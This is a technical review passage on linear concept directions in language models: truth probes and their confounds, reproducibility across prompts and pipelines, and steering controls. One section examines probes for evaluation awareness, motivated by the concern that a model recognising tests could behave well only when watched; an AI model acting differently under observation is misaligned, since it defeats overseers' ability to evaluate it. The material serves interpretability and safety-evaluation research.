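Marks and Tegmark (2023) considered this problem in *The Geometry of Truth*, where they looked for a truth direction in Meta's LLaMA-2 models. They wrote simple statements about cities, the sizes of numbers and the meanings of Spanish words, and recorded the activation at the final punctuation mark. They suspected that a model might represent "close association" between the two names in a sentence, which would correlate positively with truth in ordinary statements and negatively in negated ones. For example, *Paris* and *France* are closely associated, but "The city of Paris is not in France" is false.

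In the notation above, with n for association, the two sets of statements give

δ(ordinary) = t + n and δ(negated) = t − n

If t and n are at right angles, the cosine between these directions is (‖t‖² − ‖n‖²) / (‖t‖² + ‖n‖²). It is close to −1 if association has a much larger effect on the activations than truth, 0 if the two effects are equal, and close to 1 if truth has a much larger effect. Marks and Tegmark saw all three patterns in the 13-billion-parameter model. In early layers, the direction separating true from false statements about cities was opposite in the ordinary and negated sets. The two directions were then at right angles, and in later layers they aligned.

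*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found the same progression in Llama-3.1-8B with logistic regression. From layer 4 on, a probe trained on ordinary statements about cities was almost perfect on new ones. On negated statements, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning it almost always ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, it worked on both ordinary and negated statements. At layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth, while a direction that doesn't reverse accounted for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%.

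Poulis and colleagues conclude that early probes mainly capture sentence polarity (whether a sentence contains a negation), but this can't be quite right, because none of the training statements contained one. A probe for *not* would also give every negated statement roughly the same score, so its AUROC would be about 0.5. An AUROC near 0 requires a feature that distinguishes true from false statements and reverses under negation, as association does.

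The number statements contain an even simpler nuisance, which is whether the first number is the larger one. This always goes with truth in statements like "Sixty-one is larger than fifty-four", so ρ is 1, and always with falsehood in the set with *smaller*. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that Marks and Tegmark's difference-of-means probe for *larger* was right about only 7% of the *smaller* statements in the 13-billion-parameter model, and about 55% in the 70-billion-parameter one. The probe evidently didn't transfer even in the 70-billion-parameter model, where the two sets had appeared to share a direction in a PCA plot.

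Marks and Tegmark's remedy is to balance the training data by including both statements and their opposites, so that +n and −n cancel and leave t. Probes trained this way generalised better. In the two larger models, probes trained on both kinds of number statements were more than 95% accurate on the Spanish translations, which share neither a topic nor a sentence pattern with the training data. This is strong evidence against any explanation specific to numbers.

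### Truth and probability

A language model learns to predict text, so it might represent only how probable a statement is. In LLaMA-2-70B, probability and truth correlated at .85 for statements about cities and .95 for Spanish translations, but at −.63 and −.89 for the negated versions. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model's most probable country is France, which would make the sentence false. A probe that classifies both ordinary and negated statements correctly therefore can't be relying on probability alone.

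Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on texts that are neither true nor false and end in either the most probable or the 100th most probable token. These probes did well on the Spanish translations, where probability and truth nearly coincide, but worse than chance on sets where probability and truth are negatively correlated.

This test needed statements for which the two explanations predict different results. Negation doesn't provide them for truth and common belief, because a negated statement such as "Paris is not in Australia" is both true and commonly believed. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their uncontroversial statements can't distinguish the two. Separating them would take true statements that most people reject and false ones that most people accept.

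They also prefer the difference of means to logistic regression, because logistic regression tilts away from attributes that overlap with truth, even when those attributes are uncorrelated with it. That is a good reason to use the difference of means to estimate t, but the tilt can help when measuring truth, as in the example with the weights (0.6, −0.8).

### Prominent features in unsupervised methods

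Unsupervised methods don't use truth labels, so a nuisance can mislead them even if it doesn't correlate with truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the loss of contrast-consistent search. In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers added the word *Banana* or *Shed* at random to prompts about film reviews, then applied contrast-consistent search, principal component analysis and a clustering method to activations from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

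All the methods classified the sentiment of the reviews well when no extra words were added to the text. With the added words, accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, which is chance. Principal component analysis and clustering mostly sorted the reviews by the added word, and so did many runs of contrast-consistent search, some with 100% accuracy. The runs differed only in their random starting values.

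In a more natural version, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews and gave her opinion of each one, again chosen at random. The methods found Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment. According to a footnote, they may only have detected whether the word *positive* or *negative* in her opinion matched the one in the proposed answer, so it is easier to tell that the methods found the wrong feature than to tell which feature they found.

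A difference of means computed with correct labels wouldn't have this problem. The added words are independent of the sentiment, so ρ is 0.5 and n cancels out. Logistic regression with labels worked well in all the experiments. Principal component analysis picks up whichever attribute produces the most variation, so it can still pick up the nuisance when the nuisance is balanced.

In another experiment, Alice's opinion was implicit. The prompt showed her sorting texts by topic and always giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the runs of contrast-consistent search then predicted Alice's wrong answers for new texts about companies, while the other two methods stayed accurate. According to the paper, any consistency test for knowledge will probably have this weakness, since a simulated character's beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own.

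### Transfer between kinds of truth

Later studies tested truth directions on a wider range of material, and many of the directions didn't transfer. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and applied them to HaluEval, which asks about given passages. Their AUROC on HaluEval was between 0.18 and 0.47. Probes trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, and their direction was almost at right angles to the first (absolute cosine 0.08).

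The formula shows that two datasets can give nearly perpendicular directions even if the model has a general representation of truth. Suppose the datasets share the same truth component t but have different nuisances, n₁ and n₂, each perfectly correlated with truth. Their directions are t + n₁ and t + n₂. If t, n₁ and n₂ are all at right angles and each nuisance is three times as long as t, the cosine between the directions is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. Scores below chance need a further explanation, perhaps an attribute that agrees with truth in one dataset and disagrees with it in the other, like the order of the numbers.

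Training on several datasets together can then help even if nobody has identified the nuisances. Averaging K such directions keeps t and shrinks the combined nuisance to 1/√K of its length. With nine datasets, the nuisance in this example would be at most as long as t. Joint training improved transfer in all five instruction-tuned models that *The Confidence Manifold* tested. In one model, transfer to two other datasets rose by 31 and 28 percentage points. But averaging removes only nuisances that differ between the datasets. If true statements are more commonly believed than false ones in every dataset, that component remains however many datasets we add.

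*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes transferred well among five types of truth but only to some existing tests of honesty, while a probe trained on all of them worked on every one. Transfer between the five types and sycophantic lying (telling users what they want to hear) was better in base models than in chat models, so chat training seems to make models represent the two less similarly.

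The difficulty of the statements also matters. Poulis and colleagues could decode the truth of simple facts in early to middle layers, but they could decode the truth of arithmetic and counting statements only in later layers. Transfer got worse as the number of steps needed to check a statement grew.

A probe built by contrasting true and false statements can also be applied to statements that a model cannot know to be either. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested probes based on the difference of means in 16 models, using statements about invented places, drugs and words, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". The probes could abstain when the evidence was unclear, but they often confidently classified these statements as true or false. The contrast between true and false statements about real places gives no information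 about where the invented statements should fall, and they need not fall midway between the two.

Models may learn a general truth direction because it helps them predict text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer model on texts in which true statements occurred with other true statements and false ones with false ones. The model first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false linearly, which improved its predictions of the following text. They also found supporting evidence in pretrained models. In natural text, though, the reliability of a source could be just as useful for prediction, and it would correlate with truth.

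### Logical validity and plausibility

A balanced contrast set can become unbalanced again through the way a researcher assigns the labels. Bertolazzi and colleagues gave half of their syllogisms plausible conclusions and half implausible ones, in every logical form. But they sorted the syllogisms by the model's own answers, which depended on plausibility. Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B judged these shares correctly:

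| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| valid | 100% | 61% |
| invalid | 68% | 98% |

About 42% of the syllogisms are valid. From these figures, roughly 70% of the syllogisms the model classified as valid had plausible conclusions, compared with 35% of those it classified as invalid. In general, the coefficient of plausibility, n, in the difference of means is the difference between these two shares. The "validity" direction is therefore about t + 0.35n, even though the syllogisms themselves were balanced.

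Bertolazzi and colleagues computed a separate plausibility direction by asking the model whether the conclusions were true. Its average cosine with the validity direction was between about 0.5 and 0.64 in their two main models. Their control directions, for harmlessness and for whether one term is more general than another, had cosines with the validity direction of at most 0.17 in absolute value. They infer that models represent validity and plausibility similarly and that this leads the models to confuse the two.

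The imbalance accounts for some of the similarity, but probably not for most of it. When Qwen3-14B reasoned step by step, its answers hardly depended on plausibility, and the same calculation gives a coefficient of only about 0.02. Yet across the models, the similarity was not significantly lower with step-by-step reasoning than without it. So t and n probably overlap, as service and food did in Klein's reviews. Both directions may also share a component for accepting a claim, since *valid* and *true* are both favourable verdicts. Neither control involves judging whether a claim is correct, so they don't rule this out.

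The imbalance is a bigger problem for another of their results. Across 57 combinations of models and prompts, plausibility tended to influence the answers more when the two directions were more similar (p = 0.017). Part of this association comes from the method itself. The more plausibility influences the answers, the more unevenly plausible and implausible syllogisms are split between the predicted classes, and the more of n ends up in the validity direction. Taking equal numbers of plausible and implausible syllogisms from each predicted class would remove this part of the association.

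They also tried to separate the concepts by subtracting the average activation in the plausibility task from the average in the validity task, multiplying the difference by 1.5, and adding the result to the model's activations. In Qwen2.5-32B, this reduced the influence of plausibility from 0.348 to 0.072, on a scale where 1 means that plausibility fully determines the answers, and slightly raised overall accuracy. The improvement is useful, but the vector may work by making the model attend to the premises, because the tasks differ in more than the concept. The validity task presents a whole argument while the plausibility task presents a single sentence, and they ask different questions.

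## How much a direction depends on prompt wording and pipeline choices

Researchers can test a direction's reliability by computing it again, but the result depends on what they change. The direction may stay the same when they use new texts of the same kind, yet change when they reword the prompts that elicit the concept. Even if it stays the same in both cases, it may not measure the intended concept.

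### New texts on other topics

*Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (Said, Oguntade and colleagues, 2026) tested the first kind of stability for sentiment in English, Hausa and Yoruba. For each language, native speakers wrote 100 pairs of messages on 25 topics, with one message in each pair expressing pleasure and the other annoyance. The models were AfroLlama and three versions of Gemma 4.

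They used ten topics to choose a layer, then split the other fifteen at random into groups of seven and eight. They computed a difference of means from each group and took the cosine between the two vectors. The table gives the average cosine over 100 such splits for activations at the last token, along with the accuracy of a logistic regression at the same layer. Each range covers the four models.

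| Language | Agreement between halves | Accuracy on sentiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | .737 to .870 | 97% to 100% |
| Hausa | .589 to .762 | 77% to 87% |
| Yoruba | .101 to .399 | 63% to 74% |

Low agreement between two samples doesn't mean that there is no direction to find. In Yoruba, a classifier can still predict sentiment better than chance at layers where the two samples give almost unrelated directions. By the formula that fitted Scherbakov's stories, the cosine between the two directions is about ‖δ‖² / (‖δ‖² + s²/n), where n is the number of pairs per half, here around 30. In Gemma 4 E2B, the smallest of the models, agreement was .852 in English and .101 in Yoruba. By the same formula, reaching 0.9 would take about 50 pairs per half in English and 2,400 in Yoruba. The Yoruba figure is very rough, since the 95% interval for agreement there runs from −.10 to .30.

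Said and colleagues also compared the difference of means with the weights of a logistic regression trained on the same half. These are the results for E2B at the last token, from 20 of the splits:

| Language | Difference of means | Logistic regression weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | .858 | .516 |
| Hausa | .708 | .298 |
| Yoruba | .105 | −.016 |

The difference of means agreed better than the classifier in all 23 available comparisons, and in 17 of them the interval for the gap excluded zero. But the comparison favours the difference of means, because Said and colleagues chose every layer to maximise agreement between mean differences. They also tried only one strength of regularisation (the penalty on large weights) for the classifier.

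The languages ranked in the same order in all 77 complete comparisons at the last token, though these comparisons reuse the same texts. Yoruba words split into about 2.6 to 2.9 tokens each, compared with 1.1 for English words. With only three languages, we can't separate the effect of this splitting from the effect of how much Yoruba the models saw in training. We also can't separate the effects of topic and author, because the three authors in each language wrote about different topics.

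Agreement can also be high because a direction tracks message length. When Said and colleagues averaged AfroLlama's activations over all tokens in Yoruba, the most reliable layer had an agreement of 0.943, but its direction had an absolute cosine of 0.997 with one that separates long messages from short ones. They therefore accept only layers where this cosine is below 0.15.

Scherbakov and colleagues found that, across their 1,036 concept directions, directions from separate samples agreed less when the two sets of stories had more similar vocabulary (rank correlation .59 to .65). The direction for truthfulness versus lying was among the 5% with the lowest agreement. A direction may therefore be easy to reproduce partly because the two classes use different words.

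### Thirty-six versions of one contrast

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, changed the prompt wording but kept the texts the same to study evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. Safety researchers want to measure this ability because a model that recognises tests could behave well only during them. They usually subtract activations on prompts that suggest deployment from activations on prompts that announce an evaluation, but there are many ways to announce an evaluation.

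Noël wrote six evaluation framings and six deployment framings, each used as an introduction to the same task texts. One evaluation framing states that an oversight team is watching the session. One deployment framing describes a private chat with an ordinary person, and another states that the model is an agent halfway through a job. Pairing each evaluation framing with each deployment framing gives 36 directions per model.

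Across ten models from four families, directions computed from the same framing pair on separate halves of the task texts had an average cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different framing pairs averaged 0.3749.

The method tends to make the first number high. A language model computes each activation from the text up to that point, so the activations for an introduction are the same whatever task follows. Noël averages over all the tokens, so much of each direction stays the same across tasks, and a single task text was enough to recover it at a cosine of 0.9925. But using only the last token gave almost the same gap, 0.9835 against 0.3520, so averaging doesn't explain it.

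Adding task texts makes the averages for both framings more precise but doesn't bring different framings closer together. According to Noël, 27.3% of the variance in the directions is common to all framing pairs, 39.9% belongs to the evaluation framing and 31.5% to the deployment framing. Two directions that share an evaluation framing should therefore have a cosine of about 0.67, two that share a deployment framing 0.59, and two that share neither only 0.27. For any framing pair, 5 of the other 35 share its evaluation framing, 5 share its deployment framing and 25 share neither, which gives

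(5 × 0.67 + 5 × 0.59 + 25 × 0.27) / 35 ≈ 0.37

The published average thus includes pairs with a framing in common. Two researchers who wrote both framings independently should expect a cosine nearer 0.27.

Prompt wording changes a direction much less when both classes use the same wording. Scherbakov and colleagues put their stories into five prompt formats, including plain text, a user's message and an assistant's reply. The directions from different formats had average cosines of about 0.92 to 0.97. They used the same format for both classes and averaged only over story tokens, so the effect of the format largely cancelled. When they changed the language model that wrote the stories, which can affect the two classes differently, the cosine fell to about 0.87.

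A shared instruction may not cancel out, because it can change how a model processes the text that follows. Poulis and colleagues found that asking a model to assess whether statements are correct significantly changed the geometry of its truth directions, even though the instruction was the same for true and false statements.

### Which model scores highest

Noël next used the directions to compare models. The test prompts are 400 items from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half labeled "testing" and half labeled "deployment". Following earlier studies, Noël scored each model by its largest value of |AUROC − 0.5| in any layer, so an AUROC of 0.3 counts as much as one of 0.7.

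The table gives the scores of four Qwen2.5 models for three directions, with model sizes in billions of parameters (B). All three directions use the evaluation framing about an oversight team. The last column is the correlation between the score and the logarithm of the number of parameters.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| agent halfway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
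| request to a production service | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

The largest model appears the most aware of being tested with the first framing and the least aware with the second. Across all 36 framing pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, with 21 positive values and 15 negative.

That range is weak evidence by itself. If the four scores were normally distributed noise, every correlation between −1 and +1 would be equally likely, and 36 independent draws would usually include values close to both ends. Noël provides better evidence by splitting the 400 test items in half and recomputing the slopes for each half. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.776, or 0.874 after correcting for the halved number of items. Most of the variation in slope therefore comes from the framing, not the choice of test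 items. The effect of framing could still be specific to these four models, since both halves used them.

Noël repeated the experiment on six Qwen3 models and four OLMo-2 models. Some correlations were again positive and others negative, but most were positive (67% for Qwen3 and 83% for OLMo-2).

Two published studies disagree on whether scores rise with model size. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, reported an increase across 15 models of 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, found no steady trend in Qwen2.5 and a decline in Gemma 2, where the AUROC fell from 0.756 in the smallest model to 0.586 in the largest.

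Noël attributes the disagreement to wording, but this seems doubtful. Both papers follow a method by Jord Nguyen and colleagues and describe a contrast set of 203 synthetic entries, so they probably used the same prompts. They used different models, and perhaps different formatting. The 36 directions show that wording can produce either trend, but not that it produced the trends in these two papers.

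### How much of the score belongs to the model

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed for psychological tests, divides the variance in a set of scores among the choices that went into them. Here the scores come from every combination of four models, 36 framing pairs and four blocks of test items. Some framings raise the scores of all models, which doesn't distort comparisons between them. The distortion comes from interactions, where a framing raises some models' scores and lowers others', as in the table.

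Write σ²_m for the variance between models, σ²_mf for the interaction of model and framing, σ²_mi for that of model and item block, and σ²_r for the rest. With k framing pairs and n item blocks, the generalizability coefficient is

Eρ² = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mf/k + σ²_mi/n + σ²_r/(kn))

It is the share of the variance between models' observed scores that reflects lasting differences between them. Psychologists conventionally ask for at least 0.80.

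In the Qwen2.5 data, differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the total variance, and the coefficient for a single framing pair was 0.018. The coefficient would rise to 0.541 with unlimited framings but only to 0.021 with unlimited test items. The 0.021 figure implies that the variance from the interaction between model and framing is about 47 times the variance between models.

On these estimates, no number of framings would be enough to rank the four models reliably. If the models differed as much as Manek's published scores suggest, about nine framing pairs would be enough. The estimate from the OLMo-2 models is ten pairs.

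But the 0.8% figure is very imprecise. Even under ideal conditions, a 95% interval for a variance estimated from four values runs from about a third of the estimate to 14 times the estimate. The model's share was 3.2% for Qwen3 and 13.1% for OLMo-2. This share also depends on how varied the framings are. Noël designed them to differ, and researchers working independently might write more similar ones. The interaction with framing was larger than the variance between models in all three families, so that conclusion is safer than any of the percentages.

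### Choices that papers leave out

Published descriptions of a method usually leave some details open. Noël wrote twelve versions of the pipeline that all fit the published descriptions but differ in details such as which layers enter the maximum, whether the average includes blank tokens, and how the prompt file marks the end of a line. When Noël added the version as a further factor, it accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component. During the project, a file conversion changed the line endings, which changed the tokens and reversed the sign of a main result. Noël wrote all twelve versions, so the percentage measures how much freedom the descriptions allow, not how much research groups differ in practice.

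Chaudhary and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B with three chat templates, the markers that separate a user's text from the model's. The default template gave a substantially higher score than the other two. The researchers suggest that the developers had optimised it, and they used developers' templates throughout.

Picking the best layer adds more uncertainty. Manek reports that the layer with the highest score changes with model size. In Qwen2.5 this peak lies 96 to 97% of the way through the 1.5B and 3B models, but only 2 to 3% of the way through the 14B and 32B models. When Noël resampled the test items, the peak moved across 26% of the layers in a typical model and 83% in the worst case, because many layers have almost equal scores. Noël concludes that this method can't establish a shift in depth. The typical movement is much smaller than the shift in Qwen2.5, though, so whether the objection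 applies there depends on how unstable the peak is in those models.

### Control tasks and permuted labels

An AUROC is usually compared with 0.5, but a direction without any meaning can score higher than that. Researchers who train classifiers on activations have long had a similar problem, because a powerful classifier can learn a task from almost any input. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a test for this. Each word in the vocabulary is assigned a random part of speech that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a classifier can learn the labels only by memorising words.

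They call the difference between real and control accuracy selectivity, and measured it on ELMo, an early language model.

| Classifier | Real parts of speech | Random parts of speech | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two classifiers are equally good at the real task, but the network could have reached its accuracy largely by memorising. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probing needs controls but object that this one is trivial and doesn't resemble natural language, because *love* always gets the same control label even though it can be a noun or a verb.

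Memorising isn't the problem for a difference of means, which comes from one set of prompts and receives its score on another. Noël therefore keeps everything in the pipeline and randomises only the labels of the contrast set. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the activations for the two sides of pair i, the control direction is

d = (1/N) Σᵢ sᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)

where each sᵢ is randomly +1 or −1. Any consistent difference between evaluation and deployment cancels on average. The control keeps the maximum over layers, so it receives the same advantage from that choice as the real direction.

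Noël applied this to the four smallest Qwen2.5 models in Manek's study. Manek's released notebook contains two prompt formats and doesn't record which one produced the published scores, so Noël tested both, which gave eight comparisons. Control directions reached 70% to 116% of the published score. They exceeded it only for the 7B model, where they scored 0.220 and 0.203, compared with the published 0.190. For the 0.5B model, the published score of 0.211 was about two standard deviations above the control with one format and nearly equal to it with the other. No model's published score was two standard deviations above the control with both formats.

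Sampling error explains only part of these control scores. With 200 test prompts in each class, chance moves an AUROC by about 0.03, and the largest of 36 independent deviations of that size would be around 0.07. The controls for the 0.5B and 7B models scored 0.148 to 0.220. Evidently the two classes of test prompts are so far apart that many unrelated directions partly separate them.

The result of Chaudhary and colleagues held up better. When Noël estimated how much of each score comes from taking the maximum over many layers and subtracted it, the correlation with size fell only from +0.600 to +0.561. Noël couldn't run the control with permuted labels, which would require running all 15 models again. In the released data behind the published trends, two files also store layers and items in a different order from the rest. It is unclear which order is correct, and the sign of the relationship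 with size depends on it.

### Test prompts that word counts can separate

The testing prompts in the Situational Awareness Dataset are synthetic multiple-choice questions, while the deployment prompts are requests from real users. Noël trained a classifier on word counts alone, and it separated the two with an AUROC of 0.993 on held-out items. The AUROC was 0.515 with permuted labels, and a classifier that used only length reached 0.595. Words such as *choice* and *would* indicated testing, and *write*, *message* and *me* indicated deployment.

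This means that a direction can score well here by following the format. It doesn't mean that word counts beat the concept direction, because the classifier learned from the test set's labels and the direction didn't. In Manek's results for Qwen 14B, the best layer is apparently the first of 48, and Manek records activations before each layer's attention step. Before the first layer's attention step, the activations are still the fixed vectors that the model looks up for each token, so the score can only reflect which tokens the prompt contains.

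*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated prompt format from prompt purpose in Llama-3.1-8B. A language model rewrote users' requests as benchmark questions, and the first lines of dialogues from a comprehension test served as casually worded evaluation prompts. Devbunova trained one logistic regression on ordinary benchmark questions and ordinary requests, and another on all four types of prompt. The table shows how often each regression classified a prompt as an evaluation.

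| Prompts | Trained on two types | Trained on all four |
| --- | --- | --- |
| benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| casual lines from a test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| users' requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| users' requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first classifier evidently detects the benchmark format, because rewriting the requests in a formal academic tone, without that format, had almost no effect on it.

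The second classifier is harder to interpret. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that it recovered a genuine context signal, but the classifier's training and test prompts came from the same four collections, so it could have learned to recognise each collection instead. The first line of a dialogue also may not look like a test.

Neither Noël nor Devbunova claims that models lack a representation of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes separated evaluation from deployment prompts in six other models, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Researchers could better judge whether such probes detect a prompt's purpose by training them on several benchmarks and chat collections, then testing them in both formats on collections not used in training.

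## What steering along a direction can show

Most of the evidence about concept directions so far comes from reading activations, but a direction can predict a concept well by tracking something that is only correlated with it. Steering can provide strong evidence against this explanation. If adding a truth direction to a model's activations makes it answer more truthfully, the direction seems to be more than a correlate of truth in the contrast set, because changing a mere correlate shouldn't change the behaviour. In a well-known example, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction mediates refusal in chat models.

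### Adding and removing a direction

Write s for the direction, scaled to length 1, and h for an activation. Adding the direction with strength α gives

h′ = h + αs

Removing it means subtracting the activation's projection onto it:

h′ = h − (h · s)s

Suppose h is (3, 1) and s is (0.6, 0.8), so the score h · s is 2.6. Adding αs to h with α = 2 gives (4.2, 2.6) and raises the score to 4.6. Removing the component of h along s instead gives (1.44, −1.08), which has a score of 0.

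Adding the direction tests whether more of it is enough to change the output, and removing it tests whether the output depends on it. Addition changes every text's score by the same amount, while removal sets every score to zero, which isn't always a neutral value. If true statements score around 5 and false ones around 3, removal moves both below the false statements' usual scores, to a value the model may never produce in normal use.

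### Random and orthogonal controls

Any large change to the activations can disrupt a model, so researchers compare the effect of adding a direction with the effect of adding random vectors of the same length. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) added a concept vector at one of ten tokens and asked the model which token they had changed. Three models named the correct token in 44% to 66% of cases on average. With random vectors of the same length, accuracy was below the 10% expected from guessing, so the size of the change can't explain the result.

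*The Confidence Manifold* applies such controls to truthfulness. The researchers added a direction to six chat models at every token as they answered 617 TruthfulQA questions, and varied α from −5 to +5. The table gives the reduction in errors between those extremes, in percentage points.

| Model | Learned direction | Random | Orthogonal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-7B | +9.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
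| Qwen2-1.5B | +9.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +10.0 | +2.1 | +3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +5.3 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +4.4 | +1.6 | +0.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +2.8 | −3.1 | −4.5 |

The result for Qwen2-7B is good evidence that the direction affects the answers. But the 9.1 points are the difference between the two ends of the steering range, where the error rates were 61% and 52%. Without steering, the error rate was 56%, so the improvement over normal use is about four points.

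The orthogonal control adds little to the random one because the two are almost the same vector. The orthogonal control is the random vector minus its component along the learned direction, and in Qwen2-7B's 3,584 dimensions that component is typically less than 2% of the vector's length. The effects of the two controls still differ by up to 1.4 points, which gives a rough idea of the noise. Sampling error is larger. If we treat the answers at the two extremes as independent samples, the difference between them has a standard error of about 2.8 points.

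For Gemma-2-2B, the learned direction's effect is no larger than this standard error and smaller than the orthogonal control's effect, which has the opposite sign. The paper still reports a "specificity" of 7.3 points for this model because it subtracts the control's effect from the learned direction's. A control that happens to increase errors therefore makes the learned direction look better.

The main text describes the learned direction as the weights of a logistic regression, but the appendix describes a partial least squares direction for the comparison of models. In both accounts, the researchers fitted it on 200 other TruthfulQA questions. Partial least squares first looks for the unit vector s whose score has the highest covariance with the labels. If a share p of the examples is positive, this covariance is

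p(1 − p)(s · δ)

where δ is the difference of means. It is largest when s is parallel to δ, so with a single component the method gives a difference of means, apart from any rescaling of the coordinates.

The scoring is a weak point. An answer counts as correct if it shares more words with TruthfulQA's correct answers than with its incorrect ones, so a direction that only changed the wording could also raise the score. In a separate check on 300 answers, this method agreed poorly with a language model's judgments. The paper reports no other effects of steering, such as whether the answers became vaguer.

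### Steering with a contaminated direction

Even if a direction outperforms every random control, the confound remains. In the restaurant reviews, the difference of means was t + 0.8n, where t stands for good service and n for good food. Suppose t and n are orthogonal unit vectors, and a model's output depends on the components of its activations along them. The table shows the effect of adding different unit vectors in a 4,096-dimensional space.

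| Vector added | Change in service sentiment | Change in food sentiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| t | 1 | 0 |
| t + 0.8n, rescaled | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| random | about ±0.02 | about ±0.02 |

A researcher who scores only what the model writes about the service would call the contaminated direction a success, because it has almost 80% of the effect of the pure direction and dozens of times the effect of a random vector. The confound appears only in the last column, so the researcher also has to measure food sentiment.

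Even n alone could pass the test in generated text. Once a review includes praise for the food, praise for the service becomes more likely, because the two often appear together in the model's training reviews. Changing a correlate can therefore change the behaviour, which weakens the analogy with the thermometer. A stricter test would prevent the model from mentioning the food, or have it complete reviews that already criticise the food.

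Some studies measure side effects, but usually only those that make the output less useful. Scherbakov and colleagues steered three chat models towards both ends of 1,035 concept pairs. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, for relevance to the prompt and for fluency. The researchers combined the three ratings in a harmonic mean, which is zero if any rating is zero. At the best settings, it averaged 1.18 to 1.27. Their main results don't include a random-direction control, but a random vector is very unlikely to produce hardiness when added and helplessness when subtracted. The relevance and fluency ratings don't measure whether a vector for hardiness also makes the answers more cheerful.

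They adapted the ratings from Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, whose benchmark *AxBench* (2025) compares the difference of means with other methods on two Gemma models. Prompting steered the models best, followed by fine-tuning. The difference of means was among the best methods for detecting concepts, so a method that detects concepts well evidently won't always steer well. Sparse autoencoders, which look for a model's concepts without labels, did poorly at both.

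### Separation without control

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) report an extreme example in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*. They asked Gemma 2-2B about 50 real entities and 50 invented ones, such as the capital of Norlandia. From layer 5 on, a linear classifier separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 1, and so did a difference of means. The model still made up answers about roughly 70% of the invented entities. When Galeone and colleagues added the difference of means to make the model decline more often, it declined less often and made up more answers.

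This is consistent with Belrose's theorem, which covers linear predictors of the label but doesn't guarantee that the model's answer depends on one. When the question is about Norlandia, the activation is already at the "invented" end and the model usually answers anyway, so we have little reason to expect that pushing the activation further would help.

The direction may also track how familiar a name is instead of whether the entity exists. Before the network has computed anything, the length of the name's input vector alone classified 83% of the entities correctly. Galeone and colleagues point out that one attention head also separates obscure real entities from common ones, with an AUROC of 0.993. They take this as evidence against a superficial explanation, but familiarity could explain this result too, since obscure names are less familiar than common ones.

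For another behaviour, a single direction both detected and controlled the output. The model normally puts code-block markers around JSON. Galeone and colleagues subtracted the marker's unembedding vector from that of an opening brace and added the difference vector in layers 20 to 25 of 26. This removed the markers from every answer, while none of 100 random directions of equal length had any effect. Adding this vector close to the last layer should raise the log odds of the brace over the marker, so its success is unsurprising. A direction computed from activations with and without the markers was nearly at right angles to this vector.

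Galeone and colleagues also built directions for detecting invented entities and for declining to answer from unembedding vectors, and found cosines of 0.12 to 0.20 between the two in four models. They interpret this as a stable sign that detection and control are separate, though they warn that it doesn't predict whether steering will work. But the value could come largely from the choice of words:

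| Direction | Words added | Words subtracted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| detecting | I, Unfortunately, There, It, This | The, In, Paris, Tokyo, 1 |
| declining | No, cannot, doesn't, I | The, Yes, is, It |

Both directions add *I* and subtract *The*, but they give *It* opposite signs. If all the word vectors were orthogonal and equally long, the cosine would be (1/20) / √(0.4 × 0.5), or about 0.11. We would then expect a similar value in any model, whatever it has learned about invented entities.

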